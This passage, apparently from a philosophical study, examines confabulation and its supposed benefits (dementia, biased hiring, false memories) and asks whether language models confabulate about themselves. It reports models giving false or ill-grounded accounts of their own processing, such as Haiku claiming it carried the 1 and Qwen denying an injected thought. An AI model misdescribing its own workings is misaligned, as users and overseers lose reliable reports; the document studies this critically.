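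Hedges are no more reliable. When Lindsey injected the concept of secrecy, Opus 4.1 correctly reported a thought about concealment but said it was unsure whether this was an injection or its own reflection on the task. It expressed no doubt when it missed the injected concept of the ocean, though that report was less well grounded. Two replies can't establish a pattern, but they show that a listener can't treat a hedge as a sign that the model has found a fault.

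### Models that say they cannot observe themselves

Some replies seem to fail the confidence condition. If a model writes, "I can't observe my own processing, but I probably added the units first," it is labelling its claim as a guess. On Hirstein's definition it is not confabulating about how it did the sum, even if the guess is wrong. It also appears to know that the claim is ill-grounded, so it fails the fourth condition too. Bortolotti's account has no separate confidence condition, but the reply is not confabulation on that account either if the model really recognises that it has no good grounds.

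The disclaimer is stronger evidence of doubt if it affects what else the model says. If the model opens with it, then gives a detailed account of carrying the 1, defends that account and relies on it later, the disclaimer is better evidence of its training than of doubt. A researcher could test this by asking the model to bet on its account, or to say which of several accounts of its own processing it trusts least. A model that hedges every account equally would do no better than chance at picking out the least reliable one.

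The disclaimer is also a self-description, and it can be ill-grounded too. Qwen denied an injection that was detectable in its own activations, and Gemma became much better at reporting injections once researchers weakened its tendency to refuse. A claim by either model to have no access at all to its internal states would have sounded modest but been at least partly false. A model that learned in training to make this claim, and would make it regardless of its abilities, could be confabulating about its own ignorance.

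## Arguments that confabulation benefits the person who confabulates

Under Hirstein's definition, confabulation is a failure because the person should know that the claim is ill-grounded but does not. Several philosophers agree but argue that confabulation can also benefit the person. Bortolotti gives the example of Laura, which is based on a real case. Laura has advanced dementia and spent the morning in hospital, but says that she was working at the office. Her false claim lets her think of herself as healthy and useful, and gives her something to talk about.

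A benefit is psychological if it improves a person's wellbeing or everyday functioning, and biological if it improves their chances of surviving and having children. A belief can bring one benefit without the other. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the local woods are full of snakes may live longer but enjoy life less. A benefit is epistemic if it helps a person acquire, keep or use information. Laura's story may well comfort her, but it is much less obvious that making ill-grounded claims could help anyone to know things.

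### Epistemic innocence

In *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions*, Bortolotti (2014) introduced the term "epistemic innocence" for irrational beliefs that have such a benefit. One of the paper's cases is BX, a musician who lost the use of his arms and legs in a car accident. His partner broke off contact soon afterwards, but within a year BX believed they were happily married. The delusion faded at about the time he finished his physical rehabilitation. Butler, who first reported the case, thought the delusion had held off depression while BX came to terms with his disability.

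A belief is epistemically innocent if it meets two conditions:

1. Epistemic benefit: the belief gives the person a significant epistemic benefit, such as preventing a serious epistemic harm.
2. No alternatives: the person has no less costly belief available at the time that would give the same benefit.

The name comes from criminal law. The first condition resembles a justification such as self-defence, where the act prevented serious harm. The second resembles an excuse such as duress, where the person could not have done otherwise.

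Without the second condition, and the word "significant" in the first, the term would cover far too many beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks a shop is open learns something minor when he gets there and finds it closed, but he could have looked up the opening hours. Calling a belief epistemically innocent is a modest claim, because the belief is still irrational and may do more harm than good.

### The argument about everyday explanations

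Bortolotti's main argument concerns healthy people who explain their own attitudes and choices. It has four premises:

1. The accurate explanation is usually unavailable to the person.
2. An ill-grounded explanation supports the person's perceived agency, which is their sense of being a competent and coherent agent who acts for reasons.
3. Perceived agency helps people to pursue their goals, including epistemic ones.
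4. People who share an explanation give others a chance to correct it.

An explanation can be unavailable in three ways. It is strictly unavailable if the person cannot access the information it requires, like a shopper who has never heard that position affects choice. It is motivationally unavailable if a motive stops the person from accepting it, as with Bortolotti's company director, who would not admit her bias even after a workshop on the subject. It is explanatorily unavailable if the person has heard it but dismisses it as irrelevant or absurd.

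The shopper, who cannot do any better without outside help, has a better excuse than someone who has heard the true explanation and dismissed it. The second person could have taken the explanation seriously. If dismissing the truth makes it unavailable, stubborn people will meet the no-alternatives condition more easily than open-minded ones. Bortolotti can fairly reply that some true explanations sound absurd. A person need not be stubborn to doubt, on first hearing, that they chose a pair of stockings because it was on the right.

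The case for the second premise is that an ill-grounded explanation presents a choice as made for a reason and connects it with the person's other values. The director who says she hired Tim for his confidence comes to see herself as someone who values confidence in her staff, and she may look for it when she next hires. Giving the true explanation would not help in this way, and neither would saying "I don't know." A shopper who learned how the stocking experiment worked could say, "I must have picked that pair because of where it was," but this would give her little reason to think of herself as a discerning customer.

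Bortolotti supports this with research on how people see their own preferences. Wells and Iyengar found that graduates looking for work felt better about their prospects, and were more likely to get desirable offers, if they played down how much their preferences had changed. The finding fits the argument, but it concerns the graduates' belief that their preferences were stable, not invented reasons for a choice. The causation could also run the other way, since a graduate whose search is going well has less reason to rethink what she wants.

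The third premise has more support. Bortolotti cites psychological research finding that people who see themselves as effective, or as somewhat better than they are, persist longer after setbacks, plan better and solve problems more effectively, at least in some areas of life. It is less clear that seeing themselves this way also helps people achieve epistemic goals. A student who overrates her ability in chemistry may study longer and learn more, or she may stop checking her answers.

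It is also unclear how much any single explanation contributes. Bortolotti accepts that seeming competent may not matter much when people choose between stockings, but expects larger effects for moral views and hiring decisions, which people identify with more closely.

Bortolotti supports the fourth premise with Hugo Mercier's argument that giving reasons is especially useful in groups, because other people can evaluate and correct them. Once the director has said that Tim has more experience than Arya, a colleague can check their CVs.

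The second and fourth premises are in tension. The director loses some of her flattering picture of herself if the colleague corrects her, and she keeps a false belief if nobody does. She could get both benefits by accepting that she was wrong about Tim while still thinking of herself as someone who acts for reasons, but she would need to be fairly secure and have a tactful colleague.

### A biased recruiter

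Sullivan-Bissett, in *Monothematic Delusion*, refers back to an argument from 2015 that some confabulated explanations are epistemically innocent. In one of the imaginary cases behind that argument, Roger is choosing job candidates to interview and thinks of himself as fair to women. He does not invite Katie, although her CV is at least as good as those of some men on his list, and he would have invited her if it had carried a man's name. When asked why, he sincerely says that her CV was weaker.

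Sullivan-Bissett argues that this answer has two epistemic benefits. It puts Roger's reason into words, so that he and his colleagues can examine it. It also makes his belief that he treats women fairly consistent with his belief that he turned Katie down. He could not get these benefits by admitting his bias, because his wish to be fair makes that explanation motivationally unavailable to him.

Neither benefit gets Katie an interview, and the second is doubtful. Roger's beliefs fit together only because one of them is false, and the conflict his answer removed might have prompted him to reread Katie's CV. The first benefit depends on his colleagues, because if they share his bias, they may read the CVs the same way and tell him he was right. Bortolotti acknowledges in a post on The Brains Blog that an explanation like this makes the underlying bias harder to detect.

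Roger is imaginary, and the evidence for cases like his is incomplete. Murray and Finocchiaro cite research in which people who evaluated identical CVs preferred those with white-sounding names to those with black-sounding names. No one asked these people to explain their preference, but Murray and Finocchiaro think they would probably have confabulated by citing small differences in qualifications.

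In *Monothematic Delusion*, Sullivan-Bissett asks whether the 2015 claim could still hold on an account of confabulation that leaves out motivation. It probably could. If Roger has no wish to look fair and offers the most likely reason he can think of, no motive keeps him from recognizing the true explanation. But he may still be unable to detect his bias by reflection, which would make that explanation strictly unavailable to him.

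### Distorted memories in dementia

Oliver James's book *Contented Dementia* recommends that carers avoid contradicting people with Alzheimer's disease and let them relive past situations that make them feel good and confident. The Alzheimer's Society, a charity, objected that it could not easily see how "systematic deception" served patients' interests. Both sides assumed that the patient must give up either happiness or the truth. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, argue that a false story can also help a patient keep some true beliefs.

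In one hypothetical case, a woman with dementia vividly remembers a walk on the beach with her parents 60 years ago and believes that it happened this morning. Her memory brings several false beliefs, including that her parents are alive. But it also preserves her knowledge that she grew up near the sea and loved those walks, at a time when she is losing most of what she knew about her childhood. A real patient, RM, who suffered brain damage in a car accident, often said that he had been his school's football player of the year four or five years in a row, when he had won the title once. His relatives confirmed that several of his confabulations were false versions of real events, which had typically been important to him.

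The second benefit is social. People who have lost much of their past and are afraid of getting the rest wrong tend to withdraw from others, but someone with a story to tell can keep talking and may learn something from the replies. The no-alternatives condition is also easier to meet here than in Roger's case, because the woman cannot retrieve a correctly dated version of her memory and may have lost the information that would show her the mistake, such as her own age.

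The evidence supports this argument's background assumptions better than its conclusion. Addis and Tippett compared people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease with healthy older people, and found that losing memories of one's own life was associated with giving fewer and vaguer answers to questions about who one was. This suggests that losing memories weakens a person's sense of self, but not that distorted memories protect it. Another study found that even a little socialising improves memory and thinking, but it did not test whether telling distorted stories leads people to socialise more.

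A third finding is that people with advanced dementia report greater wellbeing than people whose memory is only mildly impaired. Jetten and colleagues suggest that the more impaired patients can rebuild their past more freely because fewer facts constrain them. They may also be less aware of what they have lost, which would improve their wellbeing whether or not they confabulated.

In the cases of RM and the woman on the beach, telling the story may preserve the fact, or patients may tell stories about whatever facts they have not yet lost. Researchers could test this by following patients over time and checking whether they remember the facts in their often-told stories longer than other facts they knew equally well at the start. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett acknowledge that their claim needs more evidence and hope that others will test it.

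The argument does not imply that carers should agree with everything a patient says. Aikaterini Fotopoulou, who described RM's case, reports that as long as his stories did not disrupt his daily life, staff were encouraged neither to confirm nor to contradict them, but to respond with natural curiosity and discreetly add correct background information. If this works, RM gets both conversation and some accurate information.

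Other patients' confabulations may harm them. A person who denies that her leg is paralysed sees no reason to do exercises for it, and Bortolotti cites research in which such denial hampered rehabilitation.

### Useful mechanisms that produce false memories

Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, accept that many false memories do not benefit the person who has them, but argue that the mechanisms that produce these memories do.

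One of their examples is the word-list experiment, in which people remember a related word that was not on the list and gain nothing by doing so. In one version with six lists, participants recalled the unlisted word 40% of the time, as often as they recalled words from the middle of the lists.

Psychologists have two main explanations for the error, and both involve something useful. The first is that reading a word activates related ideas. In another experiment, people who had spent ten minutes in an office later remembered typical office objects that had not been there. The same associations would help them guess what a new office contains. The second explanation is that people remember the gist of a list after they forget the exact words. Puddifoot and Bortolotti imagine a woman, Antonia, who leaves her partner's shopping list at work. She wrongly remembers that sugar was on it, but she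 also remembers that the list was for a cake, so she can work out most of what to buy.

People also sometimes remember events they only imagined. A common explanation is that memory and imagination share a system that recombines pieces of stored information, which lets people anticipate situations unlike any they have been in.

Information that a person learns after an event can also enter their memory of it. In one of the "lost in the mall" experiments, six of 24 people came to remember a childhood event that the researchers had made up. This probably happens because a memory can change for a while after someone recalls it. Such changes can be helpful. Suppose a new colleague, Josh, walks past you without saying hello, and you later hear that his father is seriously ill. You may come to remember that Josh looked distressed. Even if you didn't notice this at the time, the revised memory is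 a better guide to how he will treat you in future.

Puddifoot and Bortolotti point out that the experiments make this mechanism look worse than it is, because researchers deliberately give participants false information. Outside the laboratory, what people hear afterwards is usually true. In one study, participants said they would deceive someone in 62.5% of situations that gave them a motive, but in only 1.6% of situations that did not.

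A mechanism counts as epistemically innocent if it has epistemic costs and significant epistemic benefits, and no available mechanism would give the same benefits without the costs. A memory that stored a complete and accurate record of every event might avoid the errors, but human memory does not work like that. Puddifoot and Bortolotti admit that this part of their case is speculative. People remember imagined events partly because they lose track of where the information came from, and Puddifoot and Bortolotti agree that this lapse has no regular epistemic benefit. This concession also weakens that part of their case, because a person who kept better track of sources could presumably avoid some of these errors and still have a flexible memory.

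Whether the argument applies to confabulation depends on how the term is defined. Robins counts the word-list error as misremembering, while the shopping mall memory is closer to confabulation. Either way, the argument concerns healthy memory systems. It is a good reason not to treat every false memory as a sign of decline, but it does not show that Henry gained anything from his false claims, which came from brain damage.

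### Would "I don't know" work better?

A person who admits ignorance might get more help than one who offers a confident story, but Bortolotti replies that this depends on how listeners interpret the admission. If they take it to mean "There is an answer, but I don't have it," they may have even more to discuss than they would after a confabulation, but if they take it to mean "I chose at random," they have nothing left to discuss. Either way, the admission supports perceived agency less well than a confabulated reason does.

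According to the reply, an honest "I'm not sure" can invite correction at least as well as confabulation. This concession makes Bortolotti's argument rely more heavily on perceived agency, and on the claim that people can't give the honest answer because they don't know that they are ignorant. That claim is plausible for the shoppers but less so for the director after her workshop, who could say, "I preferred Tim, but I may have been biased." Admitting ignorance also doesn't always make people feel less competent. A doctor who says "I'm not certain, so I'll look it up" may feel more professional for it.

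### Losing other people's trust

Listeners who notice that someone's stories are false may stop believing that person, or stop talking to them. Bortolotti thinks this danger is greater for patients such as Henry and Laura than for healthy people, whose explanations are usually plausible. The danger also grows when a confabulation leads to further false claims that listeners can easily check. Freya, the imaginary shopper who was right that her nightgown was softer, runs little risk.

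But Freya is also unlikely to learn anything from other people, since anyone who feels the nightgown will agree with her. The director's claim about Tim's experience is easy to check, which makes it easy to correct but also means it could damage her reputation. The confabulations most open to correction therefore tend to be the ones that put trust at risk, so a person will seldom get the full benefit of both correction and trust. For patients with dementia, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett reply that confabulating should be compared with saying nothing. A partly true story may be better for a conversation than silence, although they agree that the patient can lose out if someone notices the distortion and challenges it.

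### False confidence

If the sense of competence is an illusion, it may mislead people. Bortolotti answers that false beliefs can still lead to knowledge, as useful fictions do in science, and that people who see themselves as acting for good reasons may become more likely to do so. But some social psychology experiments on hiring suggest that people who feel more objective rely more on their biases. Roger's confidence in his own fairness would then contribute to his bias. Perceived agency probably helps most in tasks where persistence is useful, and least in tasks where people need to doubt themselves.

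### Are the benefits only psychological?

Much of the evidence concerns how people feel and whether they reach their goals, but people can feel better without knowing more. Bortolotti replies that exchanging information and receiving feedback are epistemic gains whether or not they make anyone happier. Keeping true beliefs about one's own life, as the woman on the beach does, is another.

Feedback helps only people who take it in, and *Delusions revisited*, another of Bortolotti's posts, concedes this about delusions. A delusion may calm someone enough to resume contact with other people, but the person may then want to share a new view of the world without listening to what others think of it. The post quotes Phil Corlett's example of a patient with Capgras syndrome who sees relatives greet his "impostor" spouse warmly and concludes that they are "in on it". For patients like him, or like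 Henry, preserving true beliefs is a more promising benefit than having false ones corrected.

### A story that nobody challenges

Elly Vintiadis describes a woman whose partner is violent. She tells herself and others that he didn't mean to push her, that he had been drinking, or that all couples fight. On Bortolotti's account, her story could be epistemically innocent. It protects her sense of agency, and because she thinks her situation is normal, she talks about it, which gives other people a chance to tell her that it is abuse. But if she lives in a society where men commonly beat women, perhaps nobody will tell her, and her story then keeps her from understanding her situation.

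Bortolotti accepts the point and replies that a belief's epistemic innocence is only potential. Whether the belief is in fact innocent depends on the person's state of mind, the evidence available to them and the society they live in. Bortolotti aimed to show that some irrational beliefs could have epistemic benefits, not to declare any particular belief innocent.

This answers the objection by weakening the thesis, which is now only that confabulating can help people learn when their listeners are willing and able to correct them. Even the woman's sense of agency is a mixed benefit, because it may help her cope with a relationship that she would be safer leaving. Bortolotti notes that Andrew Spear has similar worries about gaslighting, in which one person tries to make another distrust their own judgment. There, the listener has an interest in keeping the false story going.

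### Doubts about unstable preferences

Bortolotti says people's preferences shift with their surroundings because of emotional reactions, unconscious biases and recent cues, and that people confabulate to keep up an appearance of stability. Murray and Finocchiaro doubt that the evidence for this is strong enough. They cite reviews that pooled many studies of unconscious influences and found only small effects on behaviour, or effects limited to particular areas. Many of the original studies also found effects only under narrow conditions.

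Murray and Finocchiaro also question the assumption that people would feel less like agents if they learned how much such influences affect them. Some research suggests that people think free action requires consciousness, but it does not settle whether each free choice must begin with a conscious thought. They conclude that there is no decisive evidence either way.

These doubts do not refute Bortolotti's argument, because a shopper who did choose by position still lacks the true explanation, however rare such choices are. But they suggest that people less often need a confabulation to keep their self-image intact, particularly since in some experiments people could report their own reasons fairly accurately. The doubts also weaken the claim that a confabulation does more for perceived agency than the truth would. Murray and Finocchiaro still think confabulation is beneficial, but they look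 for its main benefits in people's dealings with one another.

### Which premises have evidence behind them

The best-supported premise is that a sense of competence helps people persist and often succeed, although the evidence is better for goals in general than for epistemic goals. The claim that people sometimes cannot tell what caused a choice is also reasonably well supported, but the claim that this is usual is not. Sharing reasons plausibly leads to correction when listeners are attentive and independent, but it does not in cases like the one Vintiadis describes.

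The everyday argument depends on the premise that confabulating supports perceived agency better than the alternatives, but this is still a conjecture. None of the studies Bortolotti cites compares people who confabulated with people who admitted ignorance or learned the truth. Researchers could make this comparison by repeating the stocking experiment and asking one group to explain their choices, encouraging a second to say "I don't know" if unsure, and telling a third about the effect of position. They could then measure how competent each person felt and how well they did on a difficult learning task. If the first group did no better than the other two, the argument would be much weaker.

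## Definitions by social function

Bortolotti examines the benefits of confabulation but defines it by its faults. Some philosophers think the definition should include the benefits. Such a definition is teleological, meaning that it explains a thing by its function or purpose. Biologists define the heart this way, as an organ whose function is to pump blood, so a diseased heart that pumps badly is still a heart.

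Murray and Finocchiaro offer a teleological account of confabulation. They take healthy people's confabulations as the standard case, and consider it a historical accident that doctors first studied confabulation in patients with brain damage. They suggest that healthy people's confabulations mostly work without being noticed, while some patients' stories are so odd that others notice them.

### Pasta boxes and marriages

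A shopper choosing among identical boxes of pasta has no reason to prefer one. Weighing every box to find a few extra grams would take more time than it is worth. Murray and Finocchiaro suggest that people have a mechanism for picking more or less at random in such cases, and that relying on it is rational. People also need to seem predictable, because that makes them easier to work with. These needs conflict when someone asks the shopper why they picked that box. An honest answer would make the choice look arbitrary, so the shopper gives a reason instead.

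This explanation does not fit every arbitrary choice. People can say "I just grabbed one" about pasta without harming their reputation, but that answer is worse in the stocking study, where the interviewer had asked shoppers to judge which pair was best. Murray and Finocchiaro acknowledge that they can't say how often people face choices of this kind outside experiments.

Murray and Finocchiaro's other main example is long-term relationships. People tend to rate their partners as more attractive than outsiders do. Between 40% and 60% of marriages end in divorce, but in one study people put their own chance of divorce at 22.6% on average, and the most common answer was 0%. Murray and Finocchiaro count such claims as confabulations and think they make relationships more resilient, because a couple with an accurate view of their prospects might give up during a bad year.

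The divorce figures show that people as a group are too optimistic, but a particular couple may have good grounds for saying 5%. The evidence of a benefit is that couples who idealise each other report being more in love, though being in love could equally well cause the idealising.

On this account, predictability and resilience matter because people pursue most of their important projects together. Early hunters who spent days bringing down a mammoth had to anticipate one another's moves and keep going when tempted to stop. Resilience also helps people give up smoking or learn an instrument.

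### Wilful ignorance

Murray and Finocchiaro think confabulation secures these benefits by keeping people ignorant of facts that would get in the way. A statement shows this wilful ignorance when:

1. it is not based on enough of the relevant information that the person has;
2. the person would not make it if they drew on enough of that information;
3. they fail to draw on it because it would harm their commitments, goals or cares.

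Suppose a husband says that his marriage will certainly last. He knows how many marriages fail, and he and his wife have separated twice. He would be less certain if he thought about these facts, but he cares about staying married and they don't cross his mind, though he never decides to avoid them. Murray and Finocchiaro call such ignorance deliberate but not intentional, because what people care about limits what they can seriously consider. If he had planned to hide the facts, he would be closer to lying.

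Their definition keeps four of Hirstein's six conditions. The other two are that the person does not know the thought is ill-grounded and that the person should know this. Their definition replaces both with the condition that the person wilfully ignores the fact that the thought is ill-grounded.

They reject the condition about not knowing because confabulators sometimes seem able to recognise that their claims are baseless. Their objection to "should know" is a dilemma. If "should" covers every kind of reason, the condition is false, since the husband may have good practical reasons to stay ignorant. If it covers only evidence, the condition is trivial, because in that sense people should do many things they never manage, such as revising all their beliefs by the exact rules of probability. But Hirstein used "should" in the sense in which a working car should start, so the dilemma does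 not apply to his condition.

The new condition distinguishes between Bortolotti's imaginary shoppers. Roberto, who praised the brightness of one of four identical pairs, could see that they were identical. If he ignored this because he wanted to seem discerning, he was wilfully ignorant. Freya's nightgown really was softer than the others, and she may have had no information suggesting that anything else decided her choice. If so, she was ignorant in the ordinary way and did not confabulate on this definition.

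### How healthy cases differ from clinical ones

Healthy people can often retract a confabulation when something else becomes more important to them, an ability that Murray and Finocchiaro call calibration. Their evidence is a study by Solomon and Vazire in which people overrated their partners' attractiveness but accurately reported what others thought of it. Murray and Finocchiaro infer that people had the accurate information all along and that the researchers' question prompted them to use it. But "I find her beautiful" and "other people find her ordinary" can both be true, so these participants may not have made a false claim that they needed to retract.

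Patients can also back away from their stories, but only briefly and with great difficulty. Murray and Finocchiaro therefore place all confabulations on a scale, from those of people who can calibrate easily to those of people who can't calibrate at all, at the clinical end. Henry, who kept to his story of a four-month marriage whatever his interviewer said, belongs near the clinical end. A patient's place on the scale does not depend on any particular brain injury. The patient's priorities might have become too rigid, for example, or the patient might no longer respond to social cues.

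Murray and Finocchiaro also judge whether a confabulation is rational by whether it fits what the person cares about. A husband's exaggerated praise of his wife usually fits what he cares about most, but an amputee's claim that the missing limb is still there usually does not, which is why it seems irrational.

This creates a problem for their definition. Wilful ignorance requires that people ignore information because it threatens something they care about. If the amputee's claim protects nothing of that kind, the amputee is not wilfully ignorant and so is not confabulating. Henry similarly had no obvious stake in having been married for four months rather than 30 years. Murray and Finocchiaro describe clinical cases as a healthy process gone wrong, which could still count as confabulation, just as a diseased heart is still a heart. But that reply needs a looser definition, on which a claim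 counts as confabulation if it comes from the right sort of process, whether or not it protects something the person cares about on that occasion.

### A drive to explain and an obligation to explain

Coltheart's *Confabulation and conversation* also starts from a healthy trait, the human "drive for causal understanding". A patient whose father no longer feels familiar and a shopper asked why she picked one pair of stockings both face something puzzling and come up with a cause for it.

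People confabulate because of a drive to explain things, but this drive can't define confabulation, because it also leads people to true explanations. Stammers thinks the drive is compatible with the rival view that patients' stories have a social role, because people give even their everyday explanations a meaning. When Laura, who has dementia, says she spent the morning at the office, she accounts for her morning and presents herself as someone with work to do.

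A drive to find causes does not explain why people so often cite reasons. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with moral statements, and the researchers then secretly reversed some of the ratings. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal. Two who had agreed that harming the innocent can be permissible defended the opposite view by saying that innocent people should never be hurt. Neither said, "My parents drummed it into me," although that would also have been a causal explanation.

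Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, draws on this pattern to argue that people believe they are obliged to know the reasons for their attitudes and to explain the attitudes by those reasons. Someone who believes that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua, for example, should be able to say that they read it on a reliable website. They would be open to criticism if they answered "no reason" or described how their brain processed the patterns on a screen, even if the description were accurate. The obligation is rational, not moral, and it does not apply in some cases, such as a craving for cake.

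On Keeling's account, people confabulate because they want to have met this obligation when they have no true reason to give. This wish leads them to give weight to a plausible reason and overlook the fact that they don't remember considering it. Keeling suggests that this is a form of self-deception that requires no intention to deceive oneself.

The account can explain why people confabulate without an audience. Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked participants to write down the reasons for their attitudes and told them that nobody would ever read the answers. The participants still confabulated, and they can't have been trying to avoid embarrassment in front of a reader. The result is also a problem for Murray and Finocchiaro, who call confabulation an essentially social act because it communicates something. They could reply that a habit people learn around others persists when they are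 alone. Murray and Finocchiaro predict only that anonymity makes confabulation less common, and they suggest testing this on people who have just signed up for a marathon. Those who care most about finishing should become noticeably less confident about keeping to their training when their answers are anonymous.

Keeling also expects people to invent reasons for their own attitudes more readily than for other people's, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly. Like Coltheart's drive, the obligation explains confabulation without defining it. Keeling leaves the definition open and applies the explanation only to healthy people who have been asked about their attitudes.

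### Living up to a false explanation

Giving a reason can also commit the speaker to future conduct. *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) contrasts two views of what people do when they ascribe beliefs and preferences to themselves. On the mindreading view, they try to report a state they were already in. On the mindshaping view, they also commit themselves to acting accordingly, and others judge them partly by whether they do. A parent who sincerely says that time with the children matters more than a promotion but works late every night eventually loses the right to be believed.

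Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a shopper who picks a pair of stockings because of its position but says she prefers its knitting pattern. Afterwards she looks for that pattern whenever she buys stockings and recommends it to friends. Her explanation of the original choice was wrong, but she has made the preference real. Strijbos and de Bruin argue that she has earned the authority to say she likes the pattern, at least from then on.

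One proposal widens Coltheart and Turner's definition so that a person might also confabulate by claiming a belief or preference and then being unable to live up to it. The proposal adds to the existing definition instead of replacing it, to avoid defining confabulation only by what happens after the claim.

The proposal highlights that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome do not keep diaries or ask others to help them make up for their memory loss, because they do not realise they need to. But failing to live up to a claim can't be enough for confabulation, because someone who sincerely resolves to exercise every morning and gives up after a week is merely weak-willed.

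### Three objections to using the word for chatbots

Pantsar and Fabry argue against saying that chatbots confabulate, relying on the idea that confabulation has a purpose. They treat "the chatbot confabulates" as a metaphor, which is supposed to help people understand an unfamiliar thing by comparing it with a familiar one. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can say which features correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear. "Life is hell" fails for the last reason, since people understand life better than hell.

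They object that "confabulation" has no settled meaning, so the comparison explains little. They also object that confabulating about the past requires the ability to remember events from one's own life, and chatbots have no such events to remember. Finally, they say people confabulate largely to make sense of themselves and of events that matter to them, and there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

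These objections appear in a 2024 preprint by Pantsar and Fabry about factual mistakes, such as a wrong date or capital city. The abstract of the version they later published in *Synthese* discusses only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting". They may not have changed their minds about confabulation, and the objections deserve an answer either way.

"Confabulation" has no settled meaning, which matters as much for self-descriptions as for facts, but writers can deal with this by saying which definition they are using. Pantsar and Fabry accept that restricting the word to false memories would remove the ambiguity. Their objection is a good reason to explain the word when using it, but it does not show that every precise use fails.

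The objection about memory is weaker against self-descriptions. A model's account of how it added two numbers, or its forecast of what it would do, need not be a memory, so the objection does not apply unless one accepts the traditional clinical definition. Some agents also store records of what they did. The objection applies to invented childhoods, because a chatbot that writes about a childhood may not be seeming to remember anything. But the lack of a real childhood does not rule out confabulation, because the definition of mnemonic confabulation that Pantsar and Fabry quote from Robins explicitly covers people who seem to remember an event that never took place.

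The objection about making sense of oneself is the most important one here. A chatbot that gets the capital of Chad wrong is plainly not trying to understand itself, but when it explains why it preferred one drug to another, its answer at least has the form of self-understanding. It is unclear whether anything in the model uses the answer for that purpose, but Hirstein's definition does not depend on this, since none of his conditions mentions a purpose. Unless confabulation must serve that purpose, the objection does not threaten the claim that models confabulate.

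### Who gains when a model misdescribes itself

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) gave an early defence of confabulation in language models in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They analysed popular collections of true and hallucinated outputs and found that the hallucinated ones were more coherent and more like stories. They argued that such text could be a resource and not just a defect, because people use stories to make sense of things and to communicate.

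This benefit would go to the people who read or use the text. The result comes from models that are now old, and it does not show that readers understood anything better. The same qualities could do harm in self-descriptions, because a coherent story about how a model reached its answer is easier to believe.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely said it had carried the 1, Anthropic might have gained a satisfied customer, but it is hard to name anything Haiku gained. In Murray and Finocchiaro's examples, by contrast, the husband who overrates his marriage is among those who benefit if it lasts.

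A model's false prediction about its own behavior can make it seem predictable. If it predicts that it would keep a correct answer under pressure, a user may rely on it more. When the model abandons a correct answer instead, the user is harmed by the mistake and may never learn that the model changed its answer.

Chatbots face a choice similar to the one between identical boxes of pasta. Suppose a user asks for a name for a character in a novel, and the model gives "Clara" and "Emma" almost equal probabilities. The software picks "Clara" at random. If the user asks why the model chose Clara over Emma, it may answer that Clara sounds more old-fashioned. An old-fashioned sound may explain why both names were likely, but it does not explain why the software picked Clara. Random selection is a known part of the chatbot's system, whereas in shoppers it is a hypothesis. But there is no sign that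 the model gives its reason because it needs to look predictable.

### Whether training supplies a purpose

Training might supply such a purpose. On one common view, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists or persists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function because only pumping helped animals survive. Training could play the role for a model's replies that survival plays for hearts, since developers reward some kinds of reply and the model then produces more of them.

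If training rewarded explanations that sound right, then giving plausible explanations is a function of the trained model in this sense. Any falsehood in them would still be a by-product, like the thumping, because the people who rated the replies would presumably have been just as pleased with a clear, true explanation. Invented childhoods are even less likely to have a function, because models probably learned to write them from human text during pre-training, and most developers would rather remove them from an assistant.

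Researchers could test this by comparing a model before and after post-training. If the model's confident accounts of its methods became more common mainly where raters could not check them, that would support the idea that training had selected for plausibility.

Even if a model's explanation of itself has a function, that function might serve only people, not the model. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot Apologies* that a chatbot can produce text in the form of an apology without the social functions that an apology has between people. Similarly, a model's explanation of itself can have the form of a confabulated reason without doing for the model what such reasons do for people.

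Wilful ignorance is even harder to find in a model. Haiku seems to have had no information about how it added, so it had nothing to ignore. The Qwen model that denied an injected thought is a better candidate, because it had relevant information and did not use it. But on Murray and Finocchiaro's account, this would be wilful ignorance only if Qwen failed to use the information because it threatened something Qwen cares about. Training that makes a model deny having thoughts might also suppress the information, and it isn't obvious that having such a trained tendency amounts to caring about something.

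On their scale of calibration, the reasoning model that invented childhoods would look healthier than Henry, since one sentence in its instructions almost stopped the inventions. This odd result suggests that the scale works only for speakers who already have settled concerns, because a person who drops a story as soon as they are told to may just be compliant.

Keeling's account depends on a desire to appear to have good reasons, which a model may not have. Researchers can test the account without settling whether models have this desire, because it implies that a speaker will cite reasons and overlook its own biases. Models often cite reasons, such as the safety of a drug. But in the study where models had to pick out a teenager's text, one model often attributed its mistakes to its own stereotypes. People who want to appear to have good reasons seldom volunteer that they were biased. The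 comparison is imperfect because the researchers had already told the model the right answer, which made any reasons for a wrong choice harder to defend.

A language model's causal explanations can be explained more simply than by the drive Coltheart describes. The people who wrote the training text wanted to know the causes of things and wrote down many explanations. A model that learned to continue this text would produce causal explanations whether or not it had any drive of its own.

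### Whether a false self-description binds the model

Strijbos and de Bruin's shopper made her claim true by acting on it. A language model can do something similar within a conversation, because its earlier statements stay in the context and influence what it writes next. Suppose a model writes a letter in short sentences and wrongly explains that it did so because it prefers them. If the user then asks for a second letter, the model may write short sentences partly because of that explanation, though the explanation would still be false of the first letter.

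The effect depends on the kind of claim. After generating the claim that it adds by carrying, a model will probably carry if the user asks for written working. But there is no reason to expect it to compute a sum differently when it answers in one word, and nothing suggests that a model can deliberately change that computation. By contrast, a shopper who learns that position affects her choices can at least make sure to look at every pair.

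A chatbot without stored records also starts each conversation afresh, so a promise to stand by correct answers doesn't carry over to the next one, even if the user remembers it. Developers can change a model's behaviour by training it on descriptions of itself, but then the developers are shaping the behaviour, not the model. The main exception is agents that save notes, which can influence their later behaviour. That influence can be harmful, as it was for the household agent with false notes about a tomato.

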